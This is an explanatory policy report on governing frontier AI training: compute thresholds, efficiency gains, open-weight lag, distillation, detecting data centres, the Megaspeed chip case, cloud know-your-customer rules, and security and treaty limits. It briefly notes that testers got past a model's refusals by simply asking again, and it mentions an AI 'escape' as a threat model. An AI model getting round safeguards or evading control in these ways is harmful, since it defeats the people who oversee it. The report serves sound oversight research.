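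The number of developers is larger if one counts everyone who has passed a fixed amount of compute. Epoch AI lists 33 models, up to mid-2025, that it believes were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. They come from twelve developers, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33. The others include Meta, xAI, NVIDIA, France's Mistral, three Chinese companies and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models also reached this level. Many of its figures are educated guesses, because developers have stopped publishing how much compute they use. When it infers a model's compute from test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

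### What a run costs

A single run costs less than one might expect from the size of these companies. Dario Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", and Epoch AI estimates that its training used 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 10²⁶ FLOP run in the example takes about 69 million chip-hours. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the run would cost about $140 million, which many large companies and most governments could afford.

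Developers also pay for the experiments that precede the final training run and for the people who design them. The paper on Llama 3 lists several hundred contributors. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, according to Anson Ho's Epoch AI essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). At the American salary, a team of 500 would cost $175 million a year, more than the final run. Staying at the frontier costs the most, and Ho expects single data centres there to cost tens of billions of dollars. Cost therefore keeps the number of frontier developers low, but it is a much weaker barrier to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and it gets weaker as chips improve.

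### A fixed limit and a moving one

Two forecasts from the spring of 2025 show how much depends on the choice of limit. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from the total compute available for AI, which they assumed would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They set aside 30% to 40% of it for training models that developers release, and divided that among large and small models in the same proportions as between 2017 and 2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest.

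Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projected the compute of the largest training run from investment, hardware prices and training length. It then placed smaller models below that run according to their historical spread.

| | Kumar and Manning | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 165 by end of 2028 (103–306) | – |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 81 by end of 2028 (45–148) | about 30 by start of 2027 (10–80); 235 by 2030 (61–528) |
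| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14–16 a year (6–35) | 11 in 2030 (3–56) |

The ranges in the first column are 90% intervals, and those in the second are the results of a slow and a fast scenario. Both forecasts draw on the same database of notable models, which leaves out many small models and any that developers have kept secret, so the true totals are probably higher.

Both methods lead to the same main conclusion, that the number of models above a fixed limit multiplies while the number near the largest run hardly changes. A regulator with a limit fixed at 10²⁶ FLOP would go from covering a couple of models in early 2025 to covering dozens within four years. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the European Union's limit of 10²⁵ FLOP in the coming months. A regulator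 that instead raised its limit along with the largest run would have about fifteen new models a year to deal with.

The claim that such projects are few depends on the number of developers, not the number of models. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list average nearly three per developer. At that rate, 81 models would mean about 30 developers, and fifteen models a year would mean five or six. The estimate of 30 developers is probably too high, because the leading companies release several large models every year and their totals keep growing.

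The number of developers near the frontier could still change, plausibly to anywhere from two to twenty. Kumar and Manning note that at most two developers can work at the scale of the largest run if it takes half of all training compute, and up to twenty can if it takes 5%. In the years they cite between 2020 and 2023, the share ranged from 15% to 46%. They expected more developers to join, but in Epoch AI's slow scenario, spending on the largest runs levels off and only one or two developers keep spending at that level.

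Counting only models above a fixed compute limit also misses capable models trained with less. DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5, three of the strongest open-weight models released in December 2025 and January 2026, each took between 4.2 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimates, which is below the European limit. GPT-4 took about four times as much in 2023 (2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP), yet all three score far higher than it on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests.

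### The same capability for less compute

The reason is algorithmic efficiency. Better architectures, data and training methods let developers reach a given capability with less compute each year. Researchers agree that this is happening but disagree widely about how fast.

The lowest of the well-known estimates, about threefold a year, comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected more than 200 results on how well language models predict text, covering 2012 to 2023, and fitted a scaling law that allows the value of a unit of compute to rise over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and other colleagues, estimates about sixfold. It uses tests of ability instead of text prediction, and puts old and new models on one scale even if they were never given the same test. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress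 Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates between 16-fold and 60-fold. It measures only how quickly the compute needed to reach a level of ability falls after a frontier model has reached it.

Catching up ought to be faster than average progress, because followers already know that it can be done, and often roughly how, and can also train on the leader's outputs. Individual cases look even more extreme, but the highest estimates depend heavily on which models one compares. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and scores 147 on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K2.5, released less than seven months later, scores 148 and took about one eighty-sixth of the compute. But the compute figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and Ho thinks xAI's models were inefficient for their size. GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, scores 150 and took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP,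 only about eleven times as much as Kimi K2.5, which scores slightly lower.

The differences matter a great deal over a few years. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, and chips stay the same, the number of chips needed for a fixed capability after *t* years is:

chips after *t* years = chips today ÷ *g*ᵗ

Going from 29,000 chips to 100 is a 290-fold reduction, so *t* = ln 290 ÷ ln *g*, which gives the last column below.

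| Yearly gain | Chips after one year | Chips after two years | Years until 100 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9,700 | 3,200 | 5.2 |
| 6-fold | 4,800 | 810 | 3.2 |
| 16-fold | 1,800 | 110 | 2.0 |
| 60-fold | 480 | 8 | 1.4 |

At the $30,000 per chip that Yudkowsky and Soares assume, 100 H100s cost about $3 million. Renting them for 100 days at $2 an hour each costs about half a million. A small company could afford either, and the building would not attract attention. Faster chips would let companies of that size train highly capable models sooner.

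There are good reasons not to read the table as a forecast, especially the lower rows. Some of the most valuable improvements save more compute in large runs than in small ones. Ho gives the example of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Gains measured among very large models might therefore be smaller at the scale of 100 chips. Any broad capability presumably also requires some minimum amount of compute, and a 60-fold gain repeated for several years would soon reach that minimum. The table also covers only the final run, not the experiments that lead up to it. Repeating an old result may take few experiments if the method is published, but many if it is secret.

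Even so, the threefold estimate is enough to undermine a permanent limit. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take less than 10²⁵ in about two years.

### The most capable system and a system that is capable enough

Training the most capable models is also getting more expensive. Epoch AI reports that the compute used in the largest training run has grown about 4.6-fold a year, and that the record size for an AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Training the world's best model in 2028 will therefore probably still take an enormous project, while matching today's best model will take a much smaller one.

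Suppose a dangerous ability first appears this year in a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. If the compute needed to reproduce it falls by a factor of three each year, a developer could do so in two years with about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By then the largest run would have grown to about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A rule covering every run within a factor of ten of the largest would start at 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 19 times the compute the developer would need. If the compute needed falls by a factor of six each year, the threshold would be 76 times too high to cover that run.

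How many organisations matter depends on the harm. A lasting escape has to succeed against defenders with the newest models, so the relevant group is the handful of developers near the frontier. The difficulty of making a pathogen depends mostly on biology, which does not get harder because better models exist elsewhere. For a fixed danger like that, the relevant group is everyone who can afford the training run once efficiency gains have made it cheaper. By the end of 2028, that could be the developers of most of the 81 models that Kumar and Manning expect above 10²⁶ FLOP, and later many more.

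A delay is still useful, because if the first developers to reach a dangerous ability have to report it, everyone else gets some warning before it becomes cheap to reproduce. The length of that warning depends less on the efficiency of training than on how soon someone releases an equivalent model for free.

### How far open-weight models trail

Anyone who wants a capable model can download one without running a large training project. The open-weight lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. By most measurements, it is well under a year.

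| What the tests measure | Date of result | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

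The general figure for 2026 is an average since January. Epoch AI puts the gap at 8 index points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the other Epoch AI results come from its running list of findings, *Open-weight models*.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the most detailed tests of hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, which ranged from work a data analyst could do to work that needs ten years of experience, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also put the models in a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this test as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven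 months older. GLM-5.2 cost about $46 a run, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5.

The networks had no active defenders, so these results are weak evidence about attacks on a well-protected company. AISI also warns that they don't show whether open-weight models will match the jump in hacking ability that it saw in April 2026 with two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI's counterpart in the American government, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is more reserved about the same model. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out but "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". The two findings are compatible because AI is improving so fast that a few months make a large difference in ability.

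It is hard to tell whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figures suggest that it is, but Epoch AI's general figure rose from three months to four. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (July 2026) described a new model from Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, that rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks. Ten weeks earlier, Amodei had put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills. Epoch AI's October measurement, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model, supports the lower end of Amodei's range. Scores on well-known benchmarks probably overstate how close the trailing developers are, because they can train with those tests in mind.

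A model six months behind the most capable ones can still be used to cause harm. In another result on Epoch AI's list, GLM-5.3 took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker can do this without training a model. Safeguards are unlikely to stop the attacker, since AISI overcame DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

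Open-weight releases therefore spread a capability much faster than falling training costs do. At a sixfold yearly gain, it takes more than three years before 100 chips can repeat a 29,000-chip run, but a comparable model may be free to download within months. That model will often run on modest equipment, too. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

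Few developers make the best open-weight models, and doing so takes a substantial project. A government that could oversee all these developers could, in principle, slow the spread of capable models. But the strongest open-weight models in Epoch AI's data come from four Chinese companies, Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, so the United States and Europe could not oversee them all without China. By Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four.

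### Learning from a stronger model

Developers can keep up with less compute through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese company, of doing this with Claude. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way. That is far less than the trillions of tokens used in pre-training, but around 4 billion were enough to pass on the reasoning skills of DeepSeek-R1, a model released in early 2025.

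DeepSeek's own experiments show what is lost when a large model is used to teach smaller ones. The company used R1 to teach several smaller models from the Qwen family, then tested them on competition mathematics (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
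| Distilled | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model keeps nearly all of the mathematics score but loses almost a third of the science score. Skill at one kind of problem seems to fit into a small model more easily than broad knowledge does.

Ho uses this and other cases to ask whether distillation could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, which is roughly what Chinese and open-weight developers face. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai together. He thinks distillation reduces the compute needed for a model with broad abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. He admits that the evidence is thin. One of his better examples is Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of the reasons.

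He makes an exception for developers that care about only one narrow skill, who can save much more. For extreme harm, this is the more worrying part of his conclusion, because someone who wanted a model to help with a particular kind of attack would not need it to match Claude or GPT on everything else.

Distillation also has limits that make control easier. It requires a teacher model, so on its own it can shorten a follower's lag but not put the follower ahead. Frontier developers can watch for customers who collect outputs in bulk, or keep their best models to themselves. To build a model that reasons over many steps, a follower still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and error. If frontier developers restricted access, the lag would probably lengthen, but nobody knows by how much, because followers also learn from published research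 and by hiring each other's staff.

### AI systems that do AI research

So far, a frontier project has needed hundreds of skilled people as well as chips, which makes it easier to notice and gives more people the chance to object. AI agents might change this by doing the engineering themselves. METR found that agents can already complete projects that take experts days or weeks, and in SecureBio's test, GPT-6.2 Astra rebuilt biological AI tools from the published papers. These results are some evidence for such a change, but rebuilding a known tool is easier than deciding what to try next, and neither result shows that a handful of people could now train a frontier model.

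In April 2026 Epoch AI described the speed-up that frontier companies get from using AI in their own research as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. Ho thinks a larger speed-up would widen these companies' lead. AI agents and the experiments that test their ideas both run on chips, so a company with a million H100 equivalents can run far more automated researchers than one with 50,000. The leading projects might then employ fewer people but would need even more compute. A government could find them by their buildings at least as easily as before, but could no longer count on hearing about them from a large staff.

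Automation would affect attempts to repeat older work differently. A group that wants to reproduce a three-year-old capability on a few hundred rented chips still has to find people who can prepare the data, write the training code and fix it when it fails. With a good enough agent, which could itself be an open-weight model, the group would need very few of these people.

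## Can a government find a large training run from outside?

Nobody can guard or license a training run they don't know about. If a developer declares its sites, a government can ask what happens there. If the developer doesn't, the government has to find the site and then work out what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), separates the task of checking that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large hidden collection of chips from the task of accounting for how known data centres are used. Outside evidence is much more useful for the first task than for the second.

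### Images

AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the cooling equipment usually sits outside the building, where it shows up in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the institute uses this equipment to find and measure data centres. Its analysts look for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and a substation, a combination that distinguishes a data centre from a warehouse or a factory. Free satellite images are coarse, but they are taken often enough to show when builders clear the land and put up the walls. Commercial images, at 30 centimetres or less per pixel, are sharp enough to count the fans.

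The cooling equipment gives an estimate of the power that the computing hardware can use:

power for computing = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. That equals 211.7 megawatts by the industry's standard conversion (3 gallons a minute per "ton" of cooling, and 4,396 watts per ton), which is within 1% of the model's figure.

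Some estimates are less accurate. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, its model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This range probably makes the model look slightly more accurate than it is, because the analysts had adjusted it to fit the same figures. Mistaking the type of equipment causes larger errors. The analysts first took the cooling units at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

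Epoch AI also uses thermal images from drones, which help show whether a site is operating. A drone has to fly close to the building, so this works only where the authorities allow such flights.

Coverage of AI data centers has improved quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced a database of 13 large American sites. In November 2025 the database covered about 15% of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 3 December 2026 Epoch AI put its coverage at 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Not all of the remaining compute is hidden, since the database mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and has concentrated on the United States.

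That is impressive for a research institute with no legal powers, but Epoch AI usually learns of a site from a company announcement, a news report or another database, and then uses images to locate it. For example, its staff read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, searched the county for freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they looked like an Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that others do similar work, including SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells its data-centre model to companies. This work is good evidence that outsiders can measure data centres whose owners don't hide them, but much weaker evidence that they could do so when owners want to stay hidden. Baker and colleagues, who ask what would work against a state determined to conceal a violation,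 treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

Epoch AI warns that it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a significant amount of compute. The earlier example run, at about 40 megawatts, would fit in one of these sites, while a run the size of Grok 4's would need about 200 megawatts on the same assumptions. Images are therefore most useful for finding the sites of the very largest runs, and a legal threshold fixed at 10²⁶ FLOP already covers runs too small to be found reliably this way. Some large buildings are also hard to assess from images. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's own Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

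### Power and permits

A government can also look for data centres in permit applications and requests for grid power. In the United States, data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their backup generators burn diesel, and the permit gives the number and size of the generators. Owners often install enough generators to power the whole site, though this is becoming less common at the largest AI data centres. If a site has gas turbines, the application may include blueprints and the owner's name. Grid operators also learn about large new customers early. In 2024 MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, reported new requests for power, many of them from large data centres.

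Epoch AI had six sources for the power capacity of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Their estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and the analysts settled on 147. Agreement this close between independent sources is reassuring, but many places publish no such documents, and there a government would need help from the local authorities.

A government can demand information that a research institute can't, including readings from electricity meters. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their power use and their imports of AI chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A site's power use limits how much it can compute, though the limit is higher for chips that compute more per megawatt. Many factories and ordinary data centres also draw tens of megawatts,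 so a high reading is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove that a large training run is under way.

### Chip sales and the Megaspeed case

Chip sales records can reveal a project before anyone has built it. They list what a chipmaker sold and to whom, and in principle they cover an eight-chip server as well as a gigawatt site. They are much less informative about what happens after the first sale, because buyers can resell chips, move them or rent them out.

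The best-known case is Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that buys NVIDIA chips and rents out their computing power. A Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors set it up in 2023, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. By November 2025, Megaspeed and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware, more than any other buyer in South-East Asia. The figure is Bloomberg's, as repeated in HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. If servers and networking cost $26 billion per gigawatt, as Epoch AI assumes, $4.6 billion would buy about 177 megawatts of computing, enough for at least four runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once.

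The American government suspects that chips went on to China, where its export rules restrict them. The Department of Justice (2026) published a timeline of the investigation, written with the Department of Commerce. Commerce began investigating in 2024 after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. It asked NVIDIA for sales records in May 2025. The following month, NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed its chief executive. Justice then took over the criminal investigation.

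Even so, a Malaysian subsidiary reportedly kept receiving large shipments of NVIDIA chips for another eight months. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* attributes this claim to the New York Times and adds that NVIDIA says it had Commerce's permission for the shipments. On 23 November 2026 Commerce put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a licence to send them controlled goods, and the government will normally refuse it.

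None of this proves smuggling. The US blacklisted the companies because it saw a significant risk that they could be involved in diverting chips, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*. Alibaba, which owns one of the seven firms, disputes its listing. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and NVIDIA said in December 2025 that its own review had found no evidence of diversion, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*.

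The case shows how slowly this kind of detection can work, whatever the investigators conclude. Megaspeed was a very large customer and its supplier knew it well, but about two years passed between the start of the investigation and the blacklisting, which is many times as long as a large training run.

The Department of Justice says that, under the Trump administration, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations over allegations of smuggling "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". The total amount of smuggling is hard to estimate, because courts may not uphold all of these charges and nobody knows how many shipments the authorities missed. At $30,000 each, the 29,000 H100s in the example would cost about $870 million, so smuggling on the alleged scale could supply more than one run of 10²⁶ FLOP if the chips ended up in one place.

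*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA has since begun to require some overseas cloud companies to verify where their chips are. That would help against resale but would not reveal who uses the chips. Alibaba is Megaspeed's largest customer, according to the Financial Times. Other reports claim that Alibaba and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, trained models on advanced NVIDIA chips in data centres outside China. Senator Maria Cantwell cited those reports in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. If companies train models this way, a government can be wrong about who is training them even when every chip is where the sales records place it.

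### Why finding the building is not enough

A data centre full of AI chips may not be training anything. Epoch AI defines an AI data centre by its hardware, and notes that developers may use it to experiment on, train or deploy models. Training and inference need similar chips, the same power supply and the same cooling, so they look similar from the air. Outside observers often don't know which developer is using a site either, because the companies that rent out chips and their customers keep this secret.

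A site's size only partly narrows down what it could do. The table shows how long different amounts of hardware would take to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, using the H100 speed and power figures from the earlier example.

| Hardware | H100 equivalents | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the new American rule on cloud access | 750 | 10.6 years |
| Example run, 40 MW | 29,000 | 100 days |
| Site at the edge of Epoch AI's reliable coverage, 100 MW | 71,000 | 41 days |
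| New Carlisle, 1,037 MW | 740,000 | 4 days |

If a region has no site above a few megawatts, a government can be fairly confident that nobody is doing a frontier run in a single building there. But finding a larger site does not prove that someone is doing one. The New Carlisle site could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than a week and be used to answer users' questions for the rest of the year, and the fans on the roof would look the same throughout. Images and meters can show that a site is capable of a run, but to learn whether one is happening, a government needs information from someone inside or checks on the chips.

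### What cloud providers know about their customers

The most obvious source of information is the company that rents out the chips. It knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, and it can measure how much data passes between the chips. Thousands of chips that exchange data constantly for two months are more likely to be training a model than answering separate requests.

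"Know-your-customer" checks, a term from banking, would put this information to use. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended that the US government introduce them for companies that sell computing power, so that it could notice emerging risks earlier and respond to particular customers. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed checks on foreigners who use American cloud companies to train powerful models, and *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) expected final rules by the end of that year. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, an essay in the policy magazine Issues in Science and Technology, still describes the lack of oversight as a glaring gap, although both the Biden and Trump administrations have proposed such checks. Its example is Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government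 and used NVIDIA's A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud. This became known only because Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents.

A narrower version is now in force under an American export rule of November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It covers data centres abroad that serve companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter should obtain and keep records of how the data centre vets its customers before shipping chips, including whether companies from the listed countries own or control them, directly or indirectly. If the data centre's operator cannot or will not provide this information, the exporter must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. A data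 centre that later starts serving such a company needs US permission, even though the chips are already installed.

The rule requires a licence once a covered customer gets access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 989 × 16 = 15,824, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. Capacity in linked data centres counts towards the same total.

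This limits the hardware a customer can use, whereas most proposed AI rules count the FLOP that go into a model. A cloud provider knows a customer's capacity before the work begins, because it is in the contract, but counting FLOP is harder. A customer that has used 69 million H100-hours may have trained one model with 10²⁶ FLOP, run a thousand experiments or served a popular chatbot. A rule based on FLOP alone would produce the same report in all three cases. It would also miss capable models trained with far less compute, such as Kimi K2.5. Reports would be more useful if they also covered who the customer is, how many chips it has linked together and for how long.

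A low capacity limit also has the drawback of covering many customers who could not come near a frontier run. The American limit does so, since a customer with 750 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social-media user sees next, so somebody has to establish what the chips are doing. That is the problem the checks were meant to solve, and for now much depends on what the customer says.

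Customer checks also miss companies that train on their own hardware, as Google and Meta can. They are much better suited to OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent. Each cloud provider sees only the work on its own machines, so there is a case for sending the reports to one authority that can combine them.

### Insiders and intelligence agencies

People who work on a project know what it is for. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work could each, if fully developed, provide enough evidence to verify an agreement without the others. Unlike most checks built into the chips, these methods need no new technology and could start with little preparation. But Baker and colleagues rate all three as unproven. Whistleblowing, for example, depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

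A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. If each of *n* people would report a secret project with probability *p*, and they decide independently, then:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of 500 staff independently had a 1% chance of reporting a training run, the chance that at least one would report it is 99.3%. If AI agents replaced most of the staff and only 20 people remained, it would be 18%. Real staff don't decide independently, since a government running a secret project would choose people it trusted and could punish their families. The 99.3% figure is therefore too high for a determined state, though perhaps not for a private company.

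But people outside the project's staff also know about it. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, a 100-megawatt data centre costs about $3.8 billion to build and equip. Lenders, builders, power companies and equipment suppliers would all notice a project of that size, even if none of them knew what the chips would compute.

Intelligence agencies can collect evidence of this kind through informants, intercepted communications and hacking, without the other country's consent. Their findings are hard for anyone else to check, so they are awkward grounds for accusing another state of breaking an agreement. They are more useful for deciding where to look. A tip about a particular town narrows the search from a whole country to a few satellite images, much as the news report did for Epoch AI in Mississippi. Inspectors could then ask to visit.

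### Training spread over several sites

All of these methods work best if the hardware for a run is in one place. So far developers have kept it together because the chips constantly exchange data, but better methods for training over long distances are making that less necessary.

Some of the interest in these methods is unrelated to secrecy. In the RAND report *Pooling Europe's compute*, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) present distributed training as a way for Europe to develop frontier AI by combining sites in different countries. They recommend faster permits and grid connections, and a list of sites approved in advance. Such a project would be easy to find because each site would have gone through the usual permit and grid applications.

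A developer that wanted to avoid oversight would be harder to find. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that regulators can't rely on large clusters being visible and must also design their rules to detect and prevent illicit distributed training, with measures such as whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting. Regulators would then rely less on satellite images and more on records of who bought, rented and financed the chips. The Megaspeed investigation depended on such records and took about two years, even though the buyer was the largest in its region.

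## What would guards and inspectors at a data centre do?

Once a government knows about a large data centre, "guarding" it can mean three different jobs. A company's own security staff take orders from the company. They can search bags, keep people out and call the police, and their main task in protecting AI is to prevent the theft of model weights. State guards would take orders from a regulator, the police or the army. They would enforce a halt or the terms of a licence, so they could stop work that the owner wants to continue. International inspectors would report to a treaty body or another government. They would check whether a state's declarations are true, but could not give orders.

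Government officials are already stationed at some private sites. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses may not operate unless a government inspector is present. But at a data centre the work of guards and inspectors would conflict, because good company security keeps foreign governments away from the chips, while a treaty would bring a rival government's officials into the building.

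### Company security and RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the usual standard for judging company security, defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
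| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

To work out what each level requires, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 methods of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. The experts helped score how feasible each method is for each type of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. A defence against a method belongs to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for it. Eight methods are probably out of reach for criminals but not for states. Only seven involve unauthorised physical access, including an armed break-in and a military takeover, so guards help with a small part of the problem. RAND assumes that the thief is a foreign state, and a company would find it much harder to protect weights from its own government.

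Frontier developers don't publish their security level. *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that most of them have just about finished SL2 and are moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. This is one person's guess, but it fits other assessments. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS, which consulted 21 security experts, concludes that AI data centres are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. One reason it gives is that companies don't bear all the harm a breach does to society, so they tend to spend too little on preventing one.

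IAPS also complained that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have since published the first version of one, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staffing, which a company has to plan years ahead. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, wants a national programme to reach that level, which suggests that he doesn't expect companies to get there by themselves. A written standard would not be enough, either. Another RAND report, on how governments enforce security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries, found that governments also need capable institutions, checks on compliance and ways to punish violations.

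### The limits in MIRI's draft agreement

Four researchers at MIRI, the institute of Yudkowsky and Soares, wrote the most detailed plan for inspectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full proposed treaty with commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the treaty as one example of such an agreement, and the researchers call the treaty's numbers guesses.

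| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |
| Cluster with more than the capacity of 16 H100s | Allowed only at a declared and monitored site |

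These limits are very strict. Meta used 38 times the permitted computation to train the largest Llama 3 model, and DeepSeek-V3 also exceeded the maximum. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit on chips would affect few private individuals. Scher and colleagues chose sixteen because an unmonitored cluster of that size would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP under favourable assumptions, or five years at the speed Meta got from its chips.

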